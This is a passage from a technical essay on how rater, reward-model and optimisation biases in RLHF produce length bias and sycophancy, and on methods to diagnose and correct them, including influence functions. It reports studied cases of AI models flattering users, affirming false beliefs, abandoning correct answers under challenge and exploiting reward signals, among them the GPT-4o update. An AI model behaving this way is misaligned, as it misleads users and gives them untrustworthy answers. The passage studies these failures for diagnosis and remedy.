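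Other experiments show that people can respond to length even when it doesn't help them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding an explanation tended to improve people's evaluations of both accurate and inaccurate responses. Both results suggest that raters may take length as a sign of quality, though neither concerns choices between two responses.

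Individual words probably have smaller effects. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether raters favour words that language models overuse, such as "underscore". They generated many versions of each of 50 scientific abstracts and chose 30 pairs that matched in length but differed greatly in how many of these words they contained. Across 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

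Juzek and Ward report this as a clear preference, based on a test that treats all ratings as independent. But their regression, which allows for differences between raters and texts, implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true figure could well be 50%. The versions were also separate texts rather than edits of one another, so they may have differed in other ways.

### Comparing people with reward models

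Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrite to create pairs of responses, exaggerating one of five features in each pair: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose language models on the same pairs.

On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon, but on only about 15% of those that tested lists. The general-purpose models chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

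The problem may come partly from the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers think reward models may turn such modest imbalances into strong preferences. The experiment measured how people react when they see both versions at once, and the longer versions may have contained extra information, as the exercise example did. Still, people and models judged the same texts, so their disagreement can't come from differences in the responses.

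### Training on edited pairs

If a reward model gives length more weight than raters do, a developer can train it on pairs that separate length from content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, made such pairs from 50,000 comparisons in which the longer response was preferred. GPT-4o mini edited responses either to change the length but keep the meaning, for instance by adding or deleting filler, or to keep the length but change the content, for instance by removing details. A classifier then checked whether each edit had kept or changed the meaning as intended.

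Suppose a long response $A$ beat a short response $B$. Kim and colleagues shorten $A$ to the length of $B$, which gives $A'$. If a reference reward model favoured $A$ over $B$ but favours $B$ over most such edits, they conclude that length decided the original comparison. They add the pair $(A', B)$ to the training data with $B$ as the winner. They also add pairs in which $A$ beats a version of itself of the same length but with worse content.

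No rater compared $A'$ with $B$, so the new label reflects a change in a reward model's ranking, and the rater who chose $A$ might also have chosen $A'$. Shortening $A$ could also have removed something useful that the classifier did not detect.

Training on these pairs reduced the preference for length. On human votes in which a much shorter response had won, the original reward model agreed with the voters 25% of the time and the retrained model 49%. The retrained model had stopped favouring the longer response, but it identified the voters' choice no more often than chance. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, average accuracy rose only from 49% to 51%.

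The improvement was clearer in the policies trained with these reward models. Their responses became 45% shorter on average, and their win rate against a Llama 2 chat model rose from 28% to 33%. Their length-adjusted win rate rose from 19% to 37%. An automated judge decided these comparisons, so they do not show that people preferred the shorter answers.

### Penalising dependence on a feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, make no edited pairs, because they consider it very hard to halve a response's length and keep everything else the same. They sort responses into groups by length and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

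$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of the reward model's scores in group $m$, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty is smallest when responses of every length get the same distribution of scores.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for ignoring length. The spread of scores could be the same in every group even if lengthening raised the scores of some responses and lowered those of others. The condition is necessary only under their assumption that what raters truly value is statistically independent of length. Where complete answers tend to be longer, the penalty discourages the model from rewarding completeness, which is also a risk in Ng and colleagues' method. A second version compares the groups separately among winning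 and losing responses, which allows winners to be longer overall.

They tested both versions of the penalty on data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." began 80% of the winning responses and 20% of the losing ones. After training with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers to 93% of the test prompts. The first version reduced that share to 63%, and the second to 20%.

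Removing a bias can also reduce accuracy. In a test on film reviews, the researchers arranged the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular subject, such as music. The second version cut the resulting bias from 13.5 to 2.9 on their scale, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74% to 56%. The first version raised accuracy to 88% but left a bias of 9.5.

### Using edits to weight the original labels

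Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, avoid inventing labels for edited responses. Fixed rules edit the winning response, for instance by stripping out headings and bullet points, deleting repeated sentences or toning down confident phrases. During training, the current reward model scores the winner before and after each edit. If its lead over the loser changes a lot, or if it falls behind, the original label gets less weight:

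$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s),$$

where $s$ is the average change in the lead plus a penalty for reversals. If the lead falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the label keeps 70% of its weight. If it falls from 1.0 to −0.2, the label keeps only the minimum of 10%.

With a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, the method raised accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench from 69.0% to 73.1%. On the hardest part, where superficial cues are least reliable, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. The gains were smaller for a model twice the size. When the researchers also trained directly on the edited pairs, overall accuracy was 71.8% or 72.6%, depending on the weight given to those pairs. Both results are better than ordinary training but worse than using the edits only to set the weights.

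Accuracy also depended on when the weights were computed. Computing them once before training lowered accuracy to 66.4%, because the reward model had not yet learned the patterns that the edits were meant to reveal.

### Deciding which features should not count

All these methods need somebody to say beforehand which features are irrelevant. Wang and colleagues concede this in a footnote, where they define "true" causality as what the user believes to be true. If that belief is wrong, the reward model would learn to ignore something that raters have good reason to value.

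DynaCF's rules, for example, treat confident wording as a surface cue, but readers can use it to judge how far to trust an answer. In the 2024 experiments on explanations, people were less confident in an answer when the model wrote "I am not sure" than when it wrote "I am somewhat sure". When a model's wording reflects its real accuracy, a reward model that ignores such phrases loses useful information.

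Bharadwaj and colleagues propose that a reward model should choose the edited response about as often as people do, rather than be indifferent to the edit. The reward models mostly agreed with people about lists, so this target would change that preference little, but it would require a large correction for jargon and vagueness.

Their own training method is cruder, since it adds pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature is always labeled worse, but they could check the result against human choices. The models had disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and this fell to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the edited response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

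Matching human raters is not always the right aim either. Whether to correct their preference for padded answers depends on whether their labels are evidence or an exercise of authority, a distinction Coyne draws.

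## Whether raters, reward model or optimisation caused a failure

Suppose a user writes that Jacob Zuma must still be president of South Africa, and an assistant trained with RLHF agrees. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what users believe even when they are wrong. The developer could rewrite the rating instructions, recruit other raters, change the reward model or optimise less strongly. Each remedy takes time and money, and some will not help if the problem arose at another stage.

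Raters follow instructions to produce labels, the labels are used to train the reward model, and optimisation then trains the policy against that reward model. The policy's behaviour also depends on its training before RLHF and on what the product adds afterwards, such as stored information about the user.

### Replacing one stage at a time

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. To apply the idea to a pipeline, let $F(s_1, \dots, s_k)$ be the failure rate when the stages have the versions $s_1$ to $s_k$. Stage $i$ accounts for

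$$F(s_1, \dots, s_i, \dots, s_k) - F(s_1, \dots, s_i', \dots, s_k)$$

relative to a replacement $s_i'$. To measure this difference, the developer replaces one stage, reruns everything after it by the same procedure, and sees how much of the failure remains.

| Stage | What to replace | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The criteria given to raters | Labelling, reward model, optimisation |
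| Raters | The people, or their training and sources | Labelling, reward model, optimisation |
| Labels | The recorded choices, for example with experts' choices | Reward model, optimisation |
| Reward model | Its architecture or training method | Optimisation |
| Optimisation | The penalty, algorithm or length of training | Policy training only |

If the replacement raters have the same bias as the original ones, the failure will remain, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the raters did not contribute to it.

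Failure rates can also differ by chance. If the failure rate falls from 40% to 35%, with each rate measured on 1,000 separate test prompts, the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Two training runs with identical settings can also have different failure rates, so the developer needs several runs of each version. Even then, the test explains only the overall rate, and for a single bad reply the developer can usually only put limits on the probability that another pipeline would have avoided it.

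### A cheaper diagnosis

Before retraining anything, a developer can show the failing response and a better one to raters, to the reward model and to experts on the subject.

| Raters favour | Reward model favours | Experts favour | First suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response | Failing response | Better response | Reward model |
| Failing response | Failing response | Better response | Ratings: the raters or their instructions |
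| Better response | Better response | Better response | Earlier training, optimisation or the product |
| Failing response | Better response | Better response | As above, though the ratings also need attention |
| Failing response | Failing response | Failing response | The developer's idea of a failure |

When the raters and the reward model both favour the better response, optimisation may have been too weak to remove a failure already present in the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy gives the failing response nine times as often as the better one, and the reward model scores the better one higher by 1. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 1$, optimisation divides the 9 to 1 odds of failure by 2.7, so the policy still fails 77% of the time. Halving $\beta$ reduces this to 55%. Weaker optimisation would make this failure more common.

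A reward model may disagree with raters because it had too few labels on pairs of that kind, not because it was badly built, in which case the remedy is more labels. Similar average preferences can also hide disagreement on individual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, but often in different pairs.

The raters available today may not be those who gave the original labels, and they may have read different instructions. Asking the same people again may not help, since their state can change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats such changes as a source of biased labels distinct from a preference for agreement. Experts may also disagree with one another, especially about moral or personal advice, and then there is no fixed standard to use in the table. Even when the table points clearly to one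 stage, it identifies only a possible cause, and the developer can't use it to determine how much of the failure would disappear if that stage were different.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version of this diagnosis. For prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, it compared persuasive replies that agreed with the user against replies that corrected the user and explained why. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also usually favoured the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

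The raters and the reward model did worse on the same cases, which points to the ratings as the cause. The raters may just have been unable to tell who was right, because the researchers had barred them from looking anything up. They also weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so the result doesn't show that they liked agreement for its own sake. The reward model favoured agreement over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, but the crowd-workers didn't judge those pairs, so it is unknown whether the model learned that preference from people.

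The same researchers also replaced the reward model. They told a policy to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was sycophantic about 75% of the time when Claude 2's reward model scored the responses, and about 25% of the time when an ideal model that always preferred the truth scored them. The reward model therefore accounted for the difference of about 50 percentage points in this test. When the ideal model still selected a sycophantic response, the policy had presumably produced no truthful one.

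Later evidence on human ratings is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses validated the user's claims in three sets of human comparisons. In all three, raters preferred the more validating response in a larger share of pairs than the less validating one. The gap between the two shares was only 1.5 percentage points for Community Alignment, but 8.6 for Chatbot Arena and 10.6 for HH-RLHF. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

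For false moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's voters pick whichever reply they like, while Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study of values. This difference in procedure may explain why their preferences differed, but the prompts and responses were also different.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to a but-for test of instructions by using an AI judge in place of raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. For each value, they wrote one set of grading criteria that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite, then trained the same small model under each set. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they emphasised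 its opposite. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction varied, so the experiment shows that instructions can cause sycophancy but not that they usually do.

### From biased comparisons to an agreeable policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in raters' choices would pass through the reward model to the policy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and suppose every response either agrees or corrects. Let $p$ be the starting policy's probability of agreeing. If the familiar factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ averages $m_1$ over the agreeing responses and $m_0$ over the correcting ones, exact optimisation changes this probability to

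$$p^* = \frac{p\, m_1}{p\, m_1 + (1-p)\, m_0}.$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the starting policy never agrees, $p$ is zero and stays zero.

When optimisation is weak, $\beta$ is large and $\exp(r/\beta)$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Agreement then rises if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. To connect that average to the labels, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a Bradley–Terry model that describes raters correctly. Differences in reward are then log odds, so

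$$\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ is a random agreeing response and $y_0$ a random correcting one.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pair. The reward for agreeing is then higher by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. If the starting policy agreed 30% of the time, optimisation with $\beta = 1$ raises this to 39%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rate rises to 96%, so a mild bias in the ratings becomes near-certain agreement even though the reward model reproduced the ratings perfectly.

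The direction of the change is less predictable than this example suggests, because agreeing responses can win most of their comparisons and still have a lower average reward. If nine tenths of agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons and the rest win 1%, agreement wins 54% overall, but its average reward is 0.09 lower because the 1% win rate counts for more on the log-odds scale.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the effect of weak optimisation. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 5. Starting from 50% agreement, weak optimisation with $\beta = 10$ raises agreement to 52%. Strong optimisation with $\beta = 1$ lowers it to 25%, because the few high-scoring corrections become much more likely. If a few agreeing responses had the very high scores instead, strong optimisation would increase agreement.

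The Bradley–Terry assumption can also make a reward model reverse the raters' average preference. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which raters' log odds favour agreement by 0.32 on average, but the best-fitting reward is 0.07 lower for agreement. They prove that the reward favours agreement if the raters' bias towards it is large enough compared with the model's error in predicting their choices.

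Researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each and scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then sampled several responses from another policy and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more responses made the selected one more likely to agree on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

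These results support the last link, from reward to behaviour. The experiment did not measure bias in the labels behind the three reward models, so the link from raters to reward rests on the mathematics. The measured preference for agreement may also partly reflect style. The researchers instructed the model to support the user in one set of responses and to check facts in the other, and did not control for length or warmth.

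They suggest the bias may be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the misconception tends to prefer the answer that repeats it. A developer could test this by having the people who wrote the prompts and a separate group rate the same pairs of answers, then training a reward model on each group's labels and comparing the resulting policies.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops optimisation from increasing agreement. Whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$, the developer subtracts $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. In the 60% example this is 0.41, exactly the advantage that the raters' bias created, and the policy keeps agreeing 30% of the time. The remaining sycophancy comes from the starting policy. They have not tried the correction in training, and it requires a reliable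 way to detect agreement.

### Labels that cause sycophancy without favouring it

Labels can make a model sycophantic even when the preferred responses are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) replaced the labels used to train OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In nearly half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large model wrote every preferred response and a much smaller one wrote every rejected response, so the labels recorded only which model wrote each response.

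The researchers measured how often OLMo abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it, for example by asking "Are you sure?" The rate was about 12% before preference training. Training on these pairs with the original labels raised it to 35%, and training with every label reversed lowered it to 0.6%. The original labels therefore caused the increase, in the sense that it would not have happened if they had been reversed. Reversing the labels is not a remedy, because it teaches the model to prefer the weaker author's answers.

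The training method also mattered. Training the model to imitate only the winning responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO, which also uses the losing ones. Six other methods that contrast winning and losing responses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

The mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe doesn't fit this dataset. An AI judge found that winning responses agreed with users slightly less often than losing ones. Where only one response endorsed a false premise, that response won just 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues think the trained model picked up a general difference between the two models that wrote the responses, the larger of which was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the other. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise found that removing suspect pairs from OLMo's data hardly helped. Someone applying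 the diagnostic table to such pairs would see the better response winning and might wrongly rule out the labels as the cause.

Another approach that takes little work is to measure sycophancy after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this for three open models on three tests. On average, the models were already about as sycophantic after learning to imitate written answers as they were at the end of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The researchers conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than human preferences.

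Their measurements show when sycophancy appeared, but not what would have prevented it. A training stage that left the rate of sycophancy unchanged might have lowered it with different labels, as the reversed labels did for OLMo. The researchers also acknowledge that much of the imitation data came from models that had already gone through preference training, so raters' preferences could have influenced the model through that data.

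The measured effect of a training stage also depends on the test. For OLMo 3, Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised the rate of abandoning correct answers only from 60.5% to 63.8%, while Blank and colleagues found that the rate more than doubled. One group used mathematical and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, and the other used multiple-choice questions with short challenges. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that separates giving way to a bare challenge from deferring to an opinion in the prompt, and that found the first largely absent before post-training. The question of which stage caused "sycophancy" may therefore have several correct answers.

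### When causes interact

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

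OpenAI called this account an early assessment and gave no failure rates for versions with one change removed. But if the account is right, it is a mistake to look for a single change that caused the failure.

An invented case shows the difficulty in numbers. A developer retrains a sycophantic assistant with better labels, with gentler optimisation, and with both:

| | Original optimisation | Gentler optimisation |
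|---|---|---|
| **Original labels** | 40% | 30% |
| **Better labels** | 35% | 5% |

Better labels alone remove 5 points, and gentler optimisation alone removes 10. Together they remove 35, so each remedy removes 20 more points when the other is already in place. This could happen if strong optimisation exploits even the small errors that remain with better labels, while the original labels cause errors large enough for even gentle optimisation to exploit. A developer who tried each remedy separately might give up on both.

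Shapley averaging, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each remedy's gain over the possible orders of applying them. Labels get $(5 + 25)/2 = 15$ points and optimisation gets $(10 + 30)/2 = 20$. These shares are convenient to report because they add up to the full 35-point improvement. Neither remedy accounts for the remaining 5 points.

However, the 15 points assigned to labels depend on a convention for dividing the total, which no experiment could establish. The two remedies' separate effects add up to 15 points, but using both together removes 35. Shapley averaging divides the extra 20 points equally. Dividing the total in proportion to the separate effects would instead give labels 11.7 points, and both rules fit the table equally well.

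The shares also depend on how we count the causes. Suppose new instructions and retrained raters improve the labels only when combined. If we count them as two causes, Shapley averaging gives them 9.2 points each, or 18.3 together, even though the pipeline is the same. The four failure rates are more informative than any shares computed from them.

Testing changes separately can also overstate their effects when the changes interact. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time before two changes and with either change alone, but 40% of the time with both. Removing either change then lowers the failure rate by 35 points, so each is a but-for cause of the whole increase, and the separate effects add up to 70 points. OpenAI's account resembles this case.

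What happens after training can also contribute to a failure. OpenAI saw some cases in which the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that, without any change to the models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 points.

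Later stages of the chain can also feed back into earlier ones, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) illustrates. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without these words and found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the responses containing them higher in 76.2% of datasets. Responses in that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

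The habit then spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality. Some of the models' outputs became training examples for later models, and GPT-5.5 had the habit too, even though it never launched with that personality. Changing GPT-5.5's own rewards might not have removed the habit, because an earlier model's reward had already shaped GPT-5.5's training data. A but-for test therefore has to include the effects of rewards used to train earlier models.

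### Cause and fault

People whose actions caused a failure may not be at fault for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a grading criterion for social harmony that instructed the judge to reward responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. If a company gave raters that instruction and they followed it, their labels would be a but-for cause of the model's sycophancy, because the model would have behaved differently with other labels. But the fault would lie with whoever wrote the instruction, since the raters did what the company asked.

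Whether people are at fault depends on what they knew, what they could have done and what their job required. The crowd-workers in the 2023 experiment couldn't look up the facts, so it would be unreasonable to blame them for believing a persuasive falsehood. Users who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up were saying they liked a reply, and had no reason to foresee how OpenAI would weight their ratings against other signals.

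The decision to release a model has its own causes. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. A sycophancy test might have kept the model from reaching the public, though the lack of one didn't make the model sycophantic. OpenAI accepted the blame for the release, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

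## Which labels changed the reward model

A developer who has traced a failure to the ratings may want to know which ratings caused it. The but-for test for whole stages also works for a single label: change the label, refit the reward model in the same way and see what differs. Let $D$ be the set of labels, $\hat\theta(D)$ the reward model's parameters after training on it, and $f$ the quantity to be explained, such as the model's loss on some test comparisons. Removing label $i$ changes this quantity by

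$$f\big(\hat\theta(D \setminus \{i\})\big) - f\big(\hat\theta(D)\big).$$

The developer could also reverse the label, as if the rater had chosen the other response, or give it less weight. These changes have different effects. Suppose 100 raters compare just the name "Cyril Ramaphosa" ($A$) with a paragraph on his career ($B$), and 60 choose $A$. The reward model fits these labels best when it scores $A$ higher than $B$ by $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.405$.

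| Change to one vote for $A$ | New lead | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Half weight | $\ln(59.5/40) \approx 0.397$ | $-0.008$ |
| Removed | $\ln(59/40) \approx 0.389$ | $-0.017$ |
| Reversed | $\ln(59/41) \approx 0.364$ | $-0.041$ |

### Retraining and its shortcut

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures the effect of removing a label by training the reward model again without it. Doing this for every label in a dataset of 15,000 means training 15,000 more reward models. Results also vary from run to run, so the developer must either fix the random choices in training, which gives the label's effect in one particular run, or average over many runs. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes how larger models led researchers to move from exact retraining towards approximations.

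The best-known approximation is the influence function, which comes from the statistics of outliers. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to reward models:

$$\mathcal{I}(i) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on label $i$, and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on a validation set, a separate group of comparisons that the developer trusts. $\mathcal{I}(i)$ is the rate at which the validation loss rises as label $i$ gets more weight. A positive value means the label is harmful, and removing label $i$ from the $n$ labels should change the validation loss by about $-\mathcal{I}(i)/n$.

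The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ measures how strongly, and in which direction, the label pushes each parameter. The push is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the reward model already assigns to the label, so surprising labels push hardest. The Hessian $H$ is the curvature of the training loss, which reflects how tightly the whole dataset constrains the parameters. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ converts the push into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves sharply. Multiplying by $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ then converts that change into a change in the validation loss.

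In the example, the reward model predicts a vote for $A$ with probability 0.6, so the pull of a vote for $A$ is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. Each of the 100 labels contributes a curvature of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The predicted effect of removing one vote for $A$ is therefore $0.4/(100 \times 0.24) = 0.0167$, and the exact effect is 0.0168.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adapts the formula to DPO, where a label's influence depends on the difference between the gradients for the winning and losing responses.

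### When the approximation fails

The formula assumes that training has reached an exact minimum of the loss, that the loss curves upwards in every direction, and that the change in weight is tiny.

Removing a large group of labels violates the last assumption. If we remove 50 of the 60 votes for $A$, adding up their separate influences predicts that the lead falls to $-0.43$, but the correct value is $\ln(10/40) \approx -1.39$. Each removal reduces the curvature, so the next one moves the parameter further, but the formula uses the curvature from before any votes were removed.

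The influence function is derived for a model trained to an exact minimum, so it can be wrong when training stops early. Suppose training starts from a lead of 0, takes one short step and stops at 0.1. Without one of the votes for $A$, the same step would have reached 0.095, a difference of 0.005. The influence function, evaluated at 0.1, gives 0.019, almost four times the actual difference, because it applies to a model that has finished adjusting to its data. This error can affect reward models, which usually train for only a few passes over the data.

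In a large network, the loss has many minima and many flat directions, and removing a label may lead training to a different minimum. The Hessian may also have no inverse. Researchers usually add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, a step called damping, which makes the calculation possible but changes the result.

The Hessian's size is another obstacle. Min and colleagues' reward model has 42 million adjustable parameters, so its Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries. They use an approximation called DataInf, which uses only products of the labels' gradients, and compress each gradient to about 65,000 numbers. DataInf's worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. They could not measure the actual error because computing exact influences for such a model is infeasible, so they tested whether the method finds labels known to be bad.

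*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) describes an early attempt to improve a reward model by removing harmful labels from about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Removing the 10% of labels with the worst influence raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. A cruder method that ignores curvature was better at finding the most helpful labels. A model retrained without the 30% of labels that this method ranked highest did no better than chance, while one retrained without the 30% that influence functions ranked highest was about 56% accurate.

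### Finding planted biases

Min and colleagues trained reward models on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF after planting one of two biases. For the length bias, they made the longer response always win in a fifth of the data, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. For the sycophancy bias, they flipped 4.17% of labels, choosing pairs in which language models had rated the winner slightly less sycophantic than the loser. They then ranked all the labels by influence.

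The detection scores below are AUCs. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label ranks as more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC, best of four simpler scores | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Unflipped labels wrongly flagged when 80% of flipped ones are caught | 34% | 51% |

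The simpler scores included the reward model's confidence in each label and the distance between training and validation examples. At the same false alarm rate, the influence function also detected more flipped labels than GPT-4o, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy.

Most flagged labels were ones the researchers had not flipped. To catch 80% of the length-biased labels, a developer would have to flag about 5,500 labels, and only one in seven of those would be flipped. For sycophancy, the share would be about one in sixteen. Influence is therefore more useful for choosing which labels a person should check than for correcting labels automatically.

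A human check on the original labels, with no planted flips, supports that use. Four annotators, two of whom wrote the paper, judged the 100 labels ranked most harmful in the length test and 100 random ones, without seeing the original choices. They judged 47 of the flagged labels wrong, compared with 13 of the random ones. In the sycophancy test, the figures were 55 and 33. A label counted as wrong if the annotators preferred the other response, and the 33 random cases suggest that some of this is ordinary disagreement between raters. The annotators agreed with 38 of the 100 labels flagged in the length test, which automatic reversal would have made wrong.

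### Harmful by whose standard

To detect length bias, Min and colleagues used a validation set of 2,629 comparisons that the shorter response had won. When they instead used comparisons that the longer response had won, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202. The method now ranked the planted labels among the most helpful, which was correct for the new validation set. A label counts as harmful if it makes the reward model worse at predicting the comparisons the developer has chosen. If those comparisons have the same bias as the raters' labels, labels that go against the bias will look harmful.

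The validation set must also resemble the training data. The AUC was only 0.620 when the short winners came from another dataset, HelpSteer2. But the validation set can be small, since about 50 comparisons gave nearly the full benefit.

The choice of validation set also affects what a repair achieves. Min and colleagues reversed the labels that ranked as most harmful and retrained the reward model:

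| Share of labels reversed | Accuracy where the shorter response won | Accuracy where the longer response won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| 3.28% | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original data, no planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% |

With 9.84% of labels reversed, the reward model was more accurate on short winners than one trained on the original data. The researchers suggest that the method had also corrected biases already present in HH-RLHF. But accuracy on long winners fell at every step. Weighted by the sizes of the two validation sets, overall accuracy rose only from 47% to 49%, no better than guessing. Reversing the labels seems mainly to have shifted the reward model towards short answers.

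In a simulation, an expert, Alice, labels 432 pairs of responses, and a non-expert, Bob, labels 8,218. Alice's labels are the standard. Both judge a response by a weighted sum of four scores: correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice gives most weight to correctness and counts verbosity against a response, while Bob, in one version, gives complexity and verbosity almost three times the weight of correctness. At the start, Bob's labels match the ones Alice would give about 73% of the time.

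The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and computed how each one affected the loss on Alice's labels. They split Bob's labels at the median influence and found the weights that best separated the helpful half from the harmful half. When Bob adopted those weights, his agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, while two methods based on the distance between examples lowered it. The accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2 points. Alice and Bob are formulas that always agree on the four scores, so the simulation doesn't show whether a person could learn from such feedback.

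### Reversing a thousand Arena votes

A developer can also act on a group of labels that share a describable feature, without estimating each label's influence. Using WIMHF, the method for describing preference data, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning in Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points. In many of these pairs, one model correctly refused a toxic request and the voter chose the model that complied.

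They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its overall performance on the benchmark did not fall.

The experiment shows how the reward model would have differed if these 1,000 votes had all gone the other way. It doesn't show how much any one vote contributed, and no policy was trained on the new rewards. The labels were reversed to make the model safer, not to record what the voters wanted. If those voters did prefer the response that complied, the new labels misreport their preferences.

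### A repair can work on labels that were not the cause

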